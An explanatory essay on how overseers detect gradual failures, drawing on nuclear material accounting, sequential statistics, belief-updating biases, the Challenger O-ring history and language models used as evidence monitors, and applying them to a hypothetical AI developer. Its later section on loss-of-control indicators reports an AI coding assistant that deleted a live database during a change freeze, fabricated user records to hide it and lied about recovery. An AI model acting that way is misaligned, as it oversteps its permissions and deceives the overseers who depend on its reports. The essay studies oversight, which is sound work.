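Nuclear inspectors have to detect both sudden and gradual losses of material, which may be caused by someone who knows how they check. At a plant that handles plutonium, the operator regularly adds deliveries to the opening stock, then subtracts shipments and the closing stock. The result, called "material unaccounted for", should be zero but almost never is, because of measurement errors. A thief could remove a large amount at once or hide a long series of small thefts within those errors.

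Suppose a plant measures its stock of material every month, with a standard deviation of 1 kg in the measurement error, and inspectors raise an alarm when at least 3 kg appears to be missing. A thief who takes 12 kg in January will almost certainly trigger the alarm that month. If the thief takes 1 kg a month instead, each monthly check has only about a 2% chance of triggering the alarm, and the chance of an alarm at some point in the year is about 24%.

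The inspectors could check only the yearly total. Independent errors partly cancel, so the error in a twelve-month total is about 3.5 kg instead of 12, and a loss of 12 kg triggers the alarm 68% of the time. But the chance of an alarm is no higher if the thief took everything in January, and the plutonium would have been gone for eleven months before the check. A cumulative sum of the monthly balances would detect the slow theft after about ten months on average, and the inspectors could keep the monthly alarm to detect a sudden theft.

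Markin and Shipley (1982), in *Timely Detection of Materials Loss*, compared several sequential tests, including Page's, by their expected time to detect a loss and their probability of catching an abrupt one. *Sequential test procedures for near-real-time accountancy* says that inspectors can't have both the most sensitive and the most timely detection. *Revisiting Statistical Aspects of Nuclear Material Accounting* compares a single yearly test of the cumulative total with more frequent tests that combine Shewhart's rule and cumulative sums. For plants that draw up frequent balances, it favours deciding as the data arrive over waiting for a fixed date.

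Real balances are harder to combine than the invented ones because January's closing stock is also February's opening stock. If the operator measures it 1 kg too low, January shows a false loss of 1 kg and February a false gain. In *Smoothing and Time Series Modeling of Nuclear Material Accounting Data*, Burr and Hamada (2014) remove this dependence between consecutive balances, then apply cumulative sums to the resulting series.

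An overseer of AI developers can miss gradual losses in the same way. If Corvane cancelled an outside evaluation, people would notice. But if it gave evaluators ten days for one model, nine for the next and eight for the one after, each cut would look like a scheduling problem. Comparing each evaluation with the previous one would show a loss of only one day each time, so the overseer should compare each with the original ten days and keep a running total of the shortfall.

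### Repeated looks and many subjects

A statistical test's 5% false-alarm rate normally holds only if the test is run once. Overseers test again whenever new data arrive, which makes a false alarm more likely. Medical researchers are also tempted to test their results while a trial is still running. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) describes the two-page note that made the problem clear to doctors. McPherson showed that testing accumulating data ten times raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to nearly 20%. The rate would be 40% if the ten tests were independent, but each new test reuses most of the data from the one before.

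McPherson's remedy was a stricter standard at each look. With ten planned looks, a threshold of 1.07% per look keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. He also wanted researchers to fix the number and timing of the looks in advance. An AI overseer can rarely do this, because a deployed system may run for years and an incident may require an extra check at any time.

Watching more subjects also produces more false alarms. An overseer who keeps five cumulative charts on each of ten developers has 50 charts. If each chart raises a false alarm every 465 weeks on average, the overseer will get one about every nine weeks. That means five or six inquiries a year into developers that have done nothing wrong.

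The overseer can compensate by raising the alarm line, and this delays detection less than one might expect. By the approximate formula in Bourazas's slides, raising the line from 5 to 9 reduces false alarms across all 50 charts to about one every ten years. The average delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation rises from 10 weeks to 18. Spiegelhalter and Best describe a related approach from the Imperial College pilot, where the team set the line partly by estimating what proportion of alarms would be false.

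### Tests that allow any number of looks

A newer family of tests doesn't require the overseer to plan when to check the data. Statisticians call these tests "anytime-valid" because the limit on false alarms holds however often the overseer checks and whenever the overseer stops. Most of them use a running score called an e-process.

An e-process works like a bet. The overseer starts with an imaginary £1 and bets every week that the chatbot has got worse, at odds that would be fair if it were normal. If the chatbot is normal, no betting strategy can make money on average. The chance that the £1 ever grows to £20 is therefore at most one in 20, a result called Ville's inequality. If the chance were higher, the overseer could make money on average by stopping at £20. An overseer who raises an alarm at £20 has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one, even after checking every day for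 ten years.

The simplest e-process multiplies the likelihood ratios of successive readings. In the chatbot checks, the £1 grows to about £22 in the seventh week, enough for an alarm, and to £164 in the tenth. The good eleventh week reduces it to £60. Even if later weeks took it below £20, the alarm would still count, because the 5% limit is on the chance of ever reaching £20.

This simple version has no floor, so the overseer loses nearly all of the £1 during fifty normal weeks. If the chatbot then gets worse by one standard deviation, the score takes about 56 weeks to reach £20. The overseer can reduce the delay by dividing the £1 in advance into a separate stake for each possible starting week, with smaller stakes for later weeks. One such division would cut the delay to about 22 weeks. The cumulative sum would take only about ten weeks, but it will eventually raise a false alarm.

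To watch 50 measures, the overseer can raise the target from £20 to £1,000. The chance of ever getting a false alarm on any of them is then at most 5%, even if the measures rise and fall together. If a shift is present from the start, the average wait for an alarm increases from about 6 weeks to about 14.

The guarantee depends on the odds being fair when nothing is wrong. If the normal count is really 103 and the overseer bets against 100, the bets make money on average even when nothing is wrong, and the 5% limit no longer holds. The overseer can instead bet against the claim that the rate is "no higher than 103", but will then take longer to detect a small rise.

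## Do people and AI monitors give the latest report too much weight?

Grabo blamed many failed warnings on the habit of judging by whatever came in last. Psychologists have tested people for this habit since the 1940s. Their experiments support her only in part, because the same person can overrate a new report in one setting and underrate it in another.

### When order matters

Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn gave the best-known explanation in *Order Effects in Belief Updating* (1992). In their belief-adjustment model, a person adjusts an existing belief a little with each new item. Ibrahim and Shehata describe the model in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment* as predicting that the stronger a belief is, the more a contrary item lowers it and the less a supporting item raises it.

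Suppose a member of Corvane's board thinks there is a 50% chance that the company's testing is failing. Each bad report moves her estimate 40% of the way to 100%, and each good report moves it 40% of the way to 0%. A bad report raises her estimate from 50% to 70%, and a good one then lowers it to 42%. If the good report comes first, her estimate falls to 30% and then rises to 58%. By Bayes' theorem, two reports of equal and opposite strength should leave her at 50% in either order. In this model the later report has more influence on her final estimate, which psychologists call a recency effect. If both reports are bad, the order makes no difference.

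Someone who reads the whole file before forming a view does something else. The opening items create a first impression, and the reader then adjusts it once for everything that follows. The early items therefore count too much, which is a primacy effect. Hogarth and Einhorn expected this only with simple items, because people who have to absorb complicated ones tend to judge them one at a time even if nobody asks them to. They also expected attention to flag in a long series, so that each new item changes the belief less. Their predictions for a mixture of good and bad evidence were:

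| Evidence | Judging after each item | Judging once at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about a dozen simple items | Recency | Primacy |
| Up to about a dozen complicated items | Recency | Recency |
| Seventeen or more items | Towards primacy | Towards primacy |

The Corvane file contains eleven complicated reports, so the model predicts that the regulator will give November's evaluation too much weight. Someone who has checked the same chatbot every day for a year is more likely to stick to an early opinion.

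Experiments have confirmed the recency prediction for mixed evidence. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) tested the model and found larger recency effects when the conflicting items were further apart in value. The effect remained after training designed to help people understand the task. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) cites a more recent experiment by Schreiner and colleagues in which people often gave the last outcome disproportionate weight.

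The model also covers people who average the evidence instead of adding it up. They treat each item as an estimate of how bad things are and move their belief towards it. If the regulator does this when it is already very worried about Corvane, a report of one slightly late document may make it less worried, because the report is milder than the earlier evidence. By the odds calculation, any report with a ratio above one should raise the regulator's estimate, however mild the report is.

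### Moving too little

In other experiments, people changed their estimates too little in response to evidence. Edwards described the standard experiment in *Conservatism in Human Information Processing* (1968). One bag holds 700 red poker chips and 300 blue ones, and another holds 300 red and 700 blue. The experimenter picks a bag at random and draws twelve chips, putting each back before drawing the next, and eight are red. Most people put the probability that this is the mostly red bag at 70% to 80%, but the correct answer is 97%. Edwards estimated that people need two to five observations to change their estimates as much as they should after one.

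The two findings are compatible. The regulator might raise its estimate from 2% to only 10% over ten bad reports, when independent reports of that strength should have raised it to 54%, and then lower it to 3% after one good evaluation. It would have given the ten bad reports too little weight and then let the newest report cancel most of their effect.

People revise their beliefs too little in some cases and too much in others, partly because of what they notice about the evidence. In Griffin and Tversky's *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (1992), students judged whether a coin favoured heads or tails, knowing that it would land on its favoured side 60% of the time. Three heads in three spins and ten heads in seventeen both imply a 77% probability that the coin favours heads, because each gives a surplus of three heads. But the typical student was about 85% confident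 after three out of three and only about 60% confident after ten out of seventeen.

*The Effect of Information Strength and Weight on Behavior in Financial Markets* (Nelson, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2001) summarises the explanation that people attend too much to how extreme information is (its strength) and too little to how statistically reliable it is (its weight). They therefore overreact to a striking result from a small sample and underreact to a modest result from a large one.

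During the slow decline in Corvane's chatbot, the ten-week total was only 10% above normal, but chance would rarely produce such a rise in two million conversations. A single transcript of the chatbot explaining how to poison someone would probably get more attention at a board meeting, even if it added no information about the rate.

People can also overreact to a run of similar news. *A model of investor sentiment* (Barberis, Shleifer and Vishny, 1998) tries to explain why share prices respond too little to single items of news, such as an earnings announcement, and too much to a series of good or bad ones. An overseer who ignored the first three bad reports on a developer could similarly overreact to the next four.

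### Stable and unstable settings

An overseer also has to decide whether the developer or AI system has changed. Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, tested how well people detect such changes. Participants saw a series of balls drawn from an urn of mostly red balls, which the experimenters might replace with an urn of mostly blue balls. The participants knew the mix in each urn and the chance of a replacement before each draw. After each ball, they estimated the probability that the replacement had happened.

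The correct answer depends heavily on the setting. Suppose the chance of a replacement is 2% per draw, and one urn is 60% red and the other 60% blue. If the first ball is blue, the probability of a replacement is 3%, and four blue balls in a row raise it to only 21%. Now suppose the chance is 20% per draw, and one urn is 90% red and the other 90% blue. One blue ball raises the probability to 69%, and a second raises it to 96%.

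People's answers differed too little between such settings. *Detecting Regime Shifts* calls this pattern "system neglect", because people react mainly to the signal and only secondarily to the system that produced it. They overreacted most often in stable settings with noisy signals and underreacted most often in unstable settings with precise signals.

AI oversight includes both situations. A developer's management and habits usually change slowly, and a resignation or a late report is a noisy signal, so the regulator reading Corvane's file is likely to overreact to the latest item. A chatbot whose developer replaces the model every few weeks and checks 200,000 conversations at a time changes often but is measured precisely. Its overseers are more likely to make the mistake of waiting for more data when the first bad check after a new release is already strong evidence. These are inferences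 from urn experiments in which participants had figures for both the noise and the chance of a change. Real overseers must estimate them.

Experience may not correct either mistake. Li, Massey and Wu (2013), in *Learning to detect change*, gave people repeated practice in twelve environments. Participants improved on average, but they learned a lot in some environments and almost nothing in others, depending partly on how consistent the feedback was. Regulators will often get no feedback, because nobody finds out whether a developer they left alone was sound.

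### How a worsening record came to look normal

Even an overseer who remembers the whole record can be misled by it. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how this happened at NASA and called it the normalisation of deviance.

Engineers designed the shuttle's booster joints on the assumption that hot gas would never damage the rubber O-rings. On the second flight, in November 1981, gas eroded 0.053 inches of a ring about 0.28 inches thick. Engineers then cut rings more deeply in the laboratory and found that one with 0.095 inches missing would still seal. This gave NASA a safety margin for damage that should not have occurred. When a flight in early 1984 came back with 0.040 inches of damage, the engineers could point out that this was less than in 1981 and well within the margin.

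Vaughan repeatedly found the same sequence. A sign of danger appeared, the engineers formally acknowledged a higher risk, they studied the evidence, NASA formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. People then judged the next piece of damage against experience that included each safe flight. In April 1985, gas eroded a ring in a different joint by 0.171 inches and reached the backup ring behind it. NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches, then waived it for one flight after another.

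This differs from recency bias because the engineers remembered the 1981 damage and often cited it as proof that the joint could tolerate some erosion. Rereading the file would have helped them only if they had also asked what the designers originally expected.

The same thing can happen with numbers, as it did when Corvane shortened evaluations a day at a time. If Corvane investigates only when the chatbot's rate of unsafe answers is more than 10% above the rate in the last month it accepted, the rate can rise by 8% a month without an investigation. In a year, that would take it from 5 to 12.6 per 10,000 conversations.

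On the evening before Challenger's last flight, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the joint temperature on the coldest earlier flight. NASA's managers objected that a flight at 75 degrees had also damaged O-rings, which sealed the joints. Both sides were looking mainly at flights with damage. The danger of cold became clear when the Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident for the president, included the undamaged flights. All four flights below 65 degrees had damaged rings in the type of joint that failed on Challenger, compared with three of about twenty warmer flights.

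Vaughan's account explains how careful people who followed the rules could accept a growing risk, but not everyone did. Six months before the accident, Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned his managers in a memo that a failed joint could kill the crew. An overseer who records only a review's final decision would lose this kind of dissent.

### What helps

Some of the best evidence on how to update comes from a four-year tournament in which volunteers made over 400,000 predictions on almost 500 geopolitical questions. Atanasov and colleagues found in *Small Steps to Accuracy* (2020) that the most accurate forecasters changed their estimates often and by small amounts, while the weaker ones tended to restate their first estimate or to revise it rarely and by a lot.

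Small revisions can add up to a large change, as in the calculation for ten independent reports on Corvane. Forecasters who restate their first estimate miss this change, and those who make large revisions probably give single pieces of evidence too much weight.

However, the forecasters chose how often to update, and those who updated frequently were also more open-minded and looked up more information. An overseer that merely revises its estimate every week may not get the same benefit. The evidence that the size of each revision matters is better, because the researchers found that training improved accuracy partly by making people's revisions smaller. But a small revision would be a mistake after a report as strong as the audit that confirmed test results had been invented.

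Intelligence agencies have trusted structured techniques more. The best known is Heuer's Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. An analyst makes a table of possible explanations and evidence, marks whether each piece of evidence fits each explanation, and prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it. This should discourage analysts from looking only for support for a favourite theory.

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) tested the technique on 50 intelligence analysts, randomly assigning each to use it or not. The trained analysts didn't follow all the steps. The evidence that the technique reduced bias was mixed, and it may have made judgements less consistent. In *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (2018), Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami reported that the analysts who didn't use the technique were slightly more accurate. Whitesmith (2019) tested whether the technique reduced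 the effects of the order in which evidence arrived, and found no statistically significant benefit.

Simple arithmetic did better. Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's probabilities so that they added up correctly and then combined the analysts' answers, which reduced the average error by 61%. Corvane's regulator could do the same by asking several staff members for separate estimates before they discuss the file. Averaging can't remove an error that everyone shares, so it would not have helped much at NASA, where most reviewers accepted the same standard.

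### Language models as judges of evidence

Developers and regulators can also use a language model as a monitor, asking it to read reports or logs and estimate how worrying they are. The order of the evidence may affect its estimate, even though the model doesn't get tired.

The effect appears to be small when recent models reason at length. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, gave models a biological hypothesis and a series of related experimental results, and asked for the probability that the hypothesis was true. In one test, they placed the same strong piece of evidence first, fourth, seventh or tenth in a list of ten. They ran this test on Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026, both set to reason at length.

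The team measured the difference on the logarithmic scale from the Corvane calculation, where a typical bad report adds 1.76 points. Claude Opus 5 gave the item 0.27 points more weight when it came later, enough to raise a probability from 50% to about 51.6%. GPT-5.6 Sol gave it 0.03 points more, a difference that could easily be chance.

Their larger problem was overreaction. Igoe and colleagues found that every untrained model, including these two, changed its estimate more after each item than the outcomes justified. Both also scored slightly worse than answering 50% every time would have, although they ranked likely hypotheses above unlikely ones fairly well. If tests showed that a monitor's reactions were twice as large as they should be on the logarithmic scale, an overseer could halve them, turning a reported ratio of 2.25 into 1.5. In one of the three areas of biology, Claude Opus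 5 also gave too much weight to broad summaries compared with specific measurements, which would be worrying in a monitor that reads developers' summaries of their own tests.

A model can score well overall and still be affected by the order of the items. The team trained a smaller model, Qwen3, to output only a number, with no written reasoning. This version made the best forecasts of all the models but also had the largest order effect, giving an item 1.01 points more weight when it came first.

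Reasoning at length seems to substantially affect how evenly language models weigh early and late evidence. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, compared 46 people with language models in 36 configurations. Players had four buttons to press. One showed red 90% of the time, and the other three did so half the time. After between 2 and 15 presses, players had to name the button that showed red more often. Some of the weaker models relied too heavily on early presses and others on late ones. Extended reasoning generally moved models closer to weighting all presses equally.

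In one game, the evidence favoured button C until about the eleventh press, then favoured A. The open model gpt-oss-20b stayed with C when it reasoned little, but moved to A a few presses after the switch when it reasoned more. All the models were worse than people at choosing which button to press next. These results from Guiomar and colleagues are some reason to let a model weigh evidence but have a person decide what to investigate.

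Older or smaller models show stronger order effects, though not always in the same direction. In *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025) tested versions of three small open models (2 to 8 billion parameters) on 100 observations from a process that changed halfway through. All gave older observations less weight. Some forgetting is correct when the process has changed, so this result alone doesn't show that the models would neglect older evidence that was still relevant. By contrast, *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) found that models held on to their earlier belief more when the evidence supporting it came first.

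The same study found that paraphrased copies of one document were often about as persuasive as separate documents. A monitor might therefore treat six articles about one leaked Corvane memo as six pieces of evidence, so somebody needs to group the articles before the monitor reads them.

*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) tested language models as jurors. The models' estimated probability of conviction fell sharply when weak evidence followed strong evidence, even when the researchers told them to follow Bayes' theorem. The paper calls this a primacy bias, but it also looks like the averaging that Hogarth and Einhorn described, in which a mild item dilutes a serious one.

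A model's earlier verdicts can also influence its later ones. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, asked twelve models for yes-or-no judgements on computer code, online comments and meals, either in a new conversation or after a series of earlier verdicts. The earlier verdicts shifted the probability of an answer by about five percentage points on average and changed the most frequent answer in 15% of cases. The shift was about twice as large on items where the model was already uncertain. Five earlier verdicts had as much effect as fifty, and their position in the conversation made no difference, so this was not a recency effect.

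The direction of the shift is less clear. Temkit reports a general drift towards "no", but under the paper's own formula the average shift is towards "yes". In a follow-up on two small models, the probability of "yes" rose even after a history of mostly "no" answers. The models in the main study included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, which newer versions have replaced, and the models tested had little room to reason before answering.

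Much less is known about models that read very long logs. *Context Rot*, a 2025 study by the database company Chroma, found that 18 models became less reliable as their input grew, even on simple tasks. The study of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol found only small order effects, but its evidence lists had at most 16 items, so that finding may not hold for a log covering months of use.

Temkit recommends starting a new conversation for each item. But a monitor that never sees the record can't spot overlapping reports, so the overseer could give it the dated list of earlier events without its own earlier verdicts. The monitor would estimate a likelihood ratio for each new report, and a separate program would combine the ratios, as Edwards proposed for human analysts in the 1960s.

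## What makes a good indicator for a developer or a deployed system?

A person or a language model can estimate ratios only for events in the file, and the checklist determines which events the overseer collects. A bad checklist fills the file with events that prove nothing, and even a good one can't produce a warning by itself, as Grabo insisted.

### Five tests from intelligence analysis

Richards Heuer and Randolph Pherson, two former CIA officers, wrote a handbook of structured techniques for analysts that includes tests for choosing indicators. Pherson Associates' *Indicators* (2012), a training presentation from Pherson's firm, lists five qualities of a good indicator. They can be applied to Corvane as follows:

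- **Observable.** The overseer can expect to hear of the event if it happens. A regulator who can't read Corvane's internal messages can't use "managers put pressure on testers".
- **Valid.** The indicator measures the thing that matters. The length of a safety report is a poor measure of how much testing went into it.
- **Reliable.** Two people with the same evidence would record the same thing. "Corvane was evasive" fails this test, but "Corvane answered fewer than three-quarters of the questions by the deadline" passes.
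- **Stable.** The indicator means the same thing from one period to the next. A hacking test that Corvane rewrites for every model fails.
- **Unique.** The indicator points to the problem and to little else.

Few events occur only when a particular problem exists, so the presentation defines an indicator as a set of conditions that would be very unlikely to occur together without the problem. One of its examples is the skin cancer melanoma. Doctors look for a mole that is asymmetrical, has an irregular border, changes colour, grows and keeps evolving. Plenty of harmless moles have one of these features, but few have them all. The same reasoning works for a developer only if the conditions don't share an innocent cause.

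### Why a resignation may prove nothing

Suppose that 60 in 100 failing developers lose a senior tester in a given year because the work has become frustrating, and that rival companies are hiring so aggressively that 60 in 100 sound developers lose one too. The likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 60, or 1, so a resignation does not change the regulator's estimate. Ten resignations, each with a ratio of 1, do not change it either, although a file listing them will look alarming.

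The regulator can make departures a more useful indicator by defining the event more narrowly. Testers might leave at more than twice the rate of other staff in 30 of every 100 failing developers and 10 of every 100 sound ones, which gives a ratio of 3. A tester's resignation within a month of being overruled about a release might have a ratio of 10, but the regulator would rarely hear about it.

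Pherson Associates recommend a simple way to find indicators like the plain resignation, which they call the Indicators Validator. Analysts write mutually exclusive scenarios across the top of a table and possible indicators down the side. They rate how likely each indicator is to appear in each scenario, then drop those with few "unlikely" ratings. For Corvane, the table needs a column for developers that are sound but overstretched:

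| Indicator | Sound | Sound but overstretched | Failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A senior tester resigns | Likely | Likely | Likely |
| The safety report is late | Unlikely | Likely | Likely |
| Corvane's tests miss most of the faults an evaluator planted | Highly unlikely | Unlikely | Likely |

The regulator should drop the resignation as an indicator. Testing with planted faults can show whether a developer is failing or only overstretched, which late reports still can't do, so it is a better use of the regulator's next month than another search for missed deadlines.

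### Leading and lagging indicators

Safety engineers in the oil and chemical industries also sort indicators by when they give warning. Lagging indicators count things that have already gone wrong, such as injuries and leaks. Leading indicators track the safeguards that should prevent such failures, for example by measuring the share of inspections that are overdue.

The standard example of relying on the wrong lagging indicator is BP's refinery in Texas City, where an explosion killed 15 workers in March 2005. Managers had treated the refinery's low injury rate as evidence that it was safe. But most refinery injuries come from things like falls and cuts, which have little to do with whether a tower of flammable liquid will overflow. The US Chemical Safety Board investigated the explosion and criticised the company's reliance on injury rates.

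The British Health and Safety Executive's 2006 guidance recommends choosing a leading and a lagging indicator for each important safeguard. For the filter that stops Corvane's chatbot from explaining how to poison people, the leading indicator could be the share of scheduled filter tests that Corvane ran on time, and the lagging indicator could be the number of dangerous answers that got through per million conversations. If the tests are on time but dangerous answers still increase, Corvane is probably testing the wrong things. If the tests are late and nothing dangerous has got through, Corvane may just have been lucky.

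The labels "leading" and "lagging" can be confusing, because a dangerous answer that nobody acts on is a lagging indicator for the filter but a leading indicator for poisonings. Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist who studied the Texas City disaster, argued in 2009 that the distinction matters less than whether an indicator shows how well the safeguards are working.

Overseers of AI developers have to rely heavily on leading indicators because the worst harms are rare or have never happened. But often nobody has checked whether a leading indicator predicts harm.

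### Scoring indicators against history

Economists have done this check for currency crises, in which a country's currency collapses or its central bank runs down its reserves to defend it. Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart (1998), in *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises*, proposed watching several economic measures, such as exports. When a measure crosses a threshold, it gives a signal that a crisis may follow within 24 months. To score an indicator, they sorted past months into four groups:

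| | Crisis within 24 months | No crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | A | B |
| No signal | C | D |

Berg and Pattillo (1999), in *Are Currency Crises Predictable?*, give the formula for the score:

noise-to-signal ratio = [B / (B + D)] ÷ [A / (A + C)]

The score is how often the indicator signals when no crisis is coming, divided by how often it signals when one is. Lower scores are better, and an indicator that scores 1 or more is useless as a warning. The score is the reciprocal of the signal's likelihood ratio, so a score of 0.5 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 2.

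Suppose that Corvane's regulator borrows 100 yearly records from drug manufacturers, and that a serious quality failure followed within two years in 20 of them. Four indicators might score as follows:

| Indicator | Signals before the 20 failures | Signals in the other 80 records | Noise-to-signal ratio | Likelihood ratio | Chance of failure after a signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors get less than half the promised time | 4 | 2 | 0.125 | 8 | 67% |
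| The company misses its own safety deadline | 10 | 16 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 38% |
| A senior quality manager leaves | 12 | 48 | 1 | 1 | 20% |
| Reported incidents fall by half | 4 | 24 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 14% |

The indicator with the best score misses 16 of the 20 failures, so a regulator who used it alone would usually get no warning before a failure. Kaminsky and colleagues faced the same trade-off between false signals and missed crises, and set their thresholds to balance the two. The best score is also the least certain because it is based on only six signals. One more false signal would reduce the indicator's likelihood ratio from 8 to 5.3.

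Real indicators vary just as much. Reinhart, Goldstein and Kaminsky (2000), in *Early Warning System*, gave the best score for currency crises, 0.22, to unusual movements in the real exchange rate (the exchange rate adjusted for prices). A crisis followed 62% of those signals, compared with a base rate of 27%. The gap between banks' lending and deposit rates scored 1.32 for currency crises and 1.48 for national banking crises. But in a study of three Latin American countries, a similar gap at individual banks scored 0.28, making it the best bank-level indicator of weak banks. An overseer therefore can't assume that a good indicator of trouble at one developer will also reveal trouble across the industry.

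Kaminsky later combined the signals into an index, weighting each indicator by the inverse of its noise-to-signal ratio, which is the same as its likelihood ratio. She added the weights instead of multiplying them, so the total was not a probability. To get a probability, she calculated how often a crisis had followed each value of the index. That step partly corrects for overlap between indicators, but it needs a long record of crises.

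Berg and Pattillo tested how well the index would have worked for someone using it before the Asian crisis of 1997. They set the thresholds using data up to April 1995, then checked the forecasts through December 1997. When an estimated crisis probability above 25% counted as an alarm, the index flagged 31 of the 122 country-months that preceded a crisis, and 52 of its 83 alarms were false. A crisis followed 37% of the alarms and 24% of the country-months without an alarm. An alarm's likelihood ratio was therefore about 1.65, not much higher than that of one bad report about Corvane.

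Scores usually fall like this on new cases because, with many candidate indicators and few crises, some indicators will fit past crises by chance, and the next crisis may have different causes. Edison (2000), in *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?*, also found that her version often missed crises or predicted ones that never came. She concluded that it was useful for deciding which countries to examine more closely, but couldn't replace ordinary surveillance.

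Overseers of AI developers have far fewer failures to learn from than economists had when they studied crises. They could test how well indicators predict milder and more common outcomes, such as confirmed breaches of a safety commitment, but an indicator that predicts small breaches may not predict a disaster.

### The seven loss-of-control indicators as a scoring system

The best-known indicator list for AI systems is the one that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues published in February 2026. Alongside its seven indicators of loss of control, they described signs that each is present:

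| Indicator | Signs to look for |
|---|---|
| Scheming | Missing or inconsistent records of the model's reasoning, and invented justifications |
| Manipulation | Behaviour that changes with how susceptible a user is |
| Deception | Different answers in tests and in real use, or misleading answers that vary between kinds of user |
| Self-preservation | Hidden errors, resistance to shutdown, a return to old behaviour after a safety update |
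| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Unusual permission requests, network connections or transfers of data |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Good results in training but worse ones in new settings, or harmful ways of meeting a stated goal |
| Drift | Gradual changes in truthfulness or in compliance with safety guidelines |

Resource acquisition does best on the five tests because network logs can record it and two people reading the logs should agree on the count. Scheming is much harder to observe reliably, because a model can give a muddled account of its reasoning without having any covert goal.

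Findings on these indicators feed into the scale of warning levels:

| Level | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indications in research, tests or real use |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on one indicator |
| 3 | A consistent pattern across deployments, two or more indicators in the same system, or growing frequency or sophistication |
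| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm, or systems that actively undermine safeguards |
| 5 | Control fundamentally compromised and harm on a large scale |

One of the paper's cases shows how hard it is to apply these levels. In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records to hide the deletion and falsely claimed nobody could restore the data. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe the event as isolated and quickly contained, which fits Level 2. But they also match this kind of behaviour to deception, self-preservation and scheming. Two indicators in one system are enough for Level 3, and the case meets several conditions for Level 4.

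The three indicators overlap, so one event can be counted more than once. Hiding a mistake counts as deception because it creates a false belief, as self-preservation because it avoids correction, and as scheming because it evades oversight. Suppose an overseer starts at a probability of 2% and gives each indicator a likelihood ratio of 3. Counting the event under all three indicators raises the probability to 36%, while counting it once raises it to only 6%.

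The scale doesn't weight its indicators either, so a single odd request for permission counts as much as repeated sabotage of a shutdown command. It also doesn't adjust for how much a system is used. If a system causes one incident per 100 million conversations, ten times as many users will produce ten times as many incidents, and the level could rise from 2 to 3. More people would be at risk, but the system would be no more dangerous per conversation.

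The paper also doesn't set a time window or a rule for lowering the level. It reports that all seven indicators have appeared across experiments and real deployments. Levels 0 and 1 were therefore already impossible when the paper was published, and they will remain so unless old incidents stop counting. The institute's August 2026 rating of Level 2 was the lowest possible given its own evidence.

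In the Institute for Security and Technology's *An AI Loss of Control “Warning Shot”* (2026), an interview with the paper's authors, Ritika Verma distinguishes Level 3 from Level 4 more simply, by whether people can still reverse the situation. By that test, the database incident would probably stay below Level 4, because the operators contained it.

These criticisms matter less if the scale is meant to communicate risk. The paper cites Britain's terrorism threat levels as a model and was written to help policymakers decide when to intervene. An overseer that wants to add up evidence needs extra rules. It could count each event once, report rates instead of totals, and let incidents expire after a year if somebody has fixed the cause. It could also require a clean record before lowering the level. To be 95% confident that a fault now occurs less than once in a million runs, the overseer needs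 about three million runs without that fault.

### The EU Code and the developers' own frameworks

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) leaves more of the choice to developers. A developer that signs must define risk tiers, describe the safeguards each tier would require, and estimate when one of its models will exceed the highest tier reached so far. It must also choose trigger points for extra, lighter tests, for example after a certain amount of time or computing power, or when more users get access. These tiers and trigger points serve as the Code's risk indicators.

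The Code has a timetable, unlike the institute's scale. Developers must reassess their safety frameworks at least every 12 months, or sooner if a near miss or another event gives reasonable grounds to think the framework is no longer adequate. Each assessment must cover every departure from the framework since the previous assessment and the reasons for it. This gives an overseer a dated record of conduct, though the Code sets no rule for how many small departures amount to a serious one.

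Weak signals are also worth collecting early because, as the Code's preamble notes, the information leading up to a serious incident is often scattered, and some of it may be lost by the time a developer learns of the incident.

Developers' own safety frameworks concentrate on what their models can do. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compared twelve of these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine set capability thresholds, most often for help with biological weapons, cyberattacks or automated AI research. Eight gave conditions for halting a model's deployment, and seven for halting its development. The details have since changed, and METR updated the comparison in December 2025.

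METR found that xAI and Magic relied heavily on numerical benchmarks, while Microsoft preferred qualitative thresholds because they are more flexible. A benchmark score is more reliable, since anyone who runs the test properly should get a similar number. But it may be less valid because, as Karnofsky noted, a model can do well on the test without having the dangerous ability. A panel of experts could judge the ability more directly, but two panels might disagree.

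Crossing a capability threshold doesn't mean that anything has gone wrong, so an overseer needs to track capability separately from conduct and behaviour.

### Two model lists

The lists below are examples of what Corvane's regulator might use in December. The first covers the developer:

| Indicator | Source | Exposure | Warning direction | Innocent explanation | Last revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
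| Evaluators get less time than promised | Evaluators' contracts and emails | Total days promised | Running shortfall grows | An evaluator asked for a shorter visit | December |
| Tests disappear from published results | Successive safety reports | Tests in the previous report | Share dropped rises | Every model now gets full marks | June |
| Testers leave faster than other staff | Staff figures | Size of each group | Gap widens | A rival hired a whole team | December |
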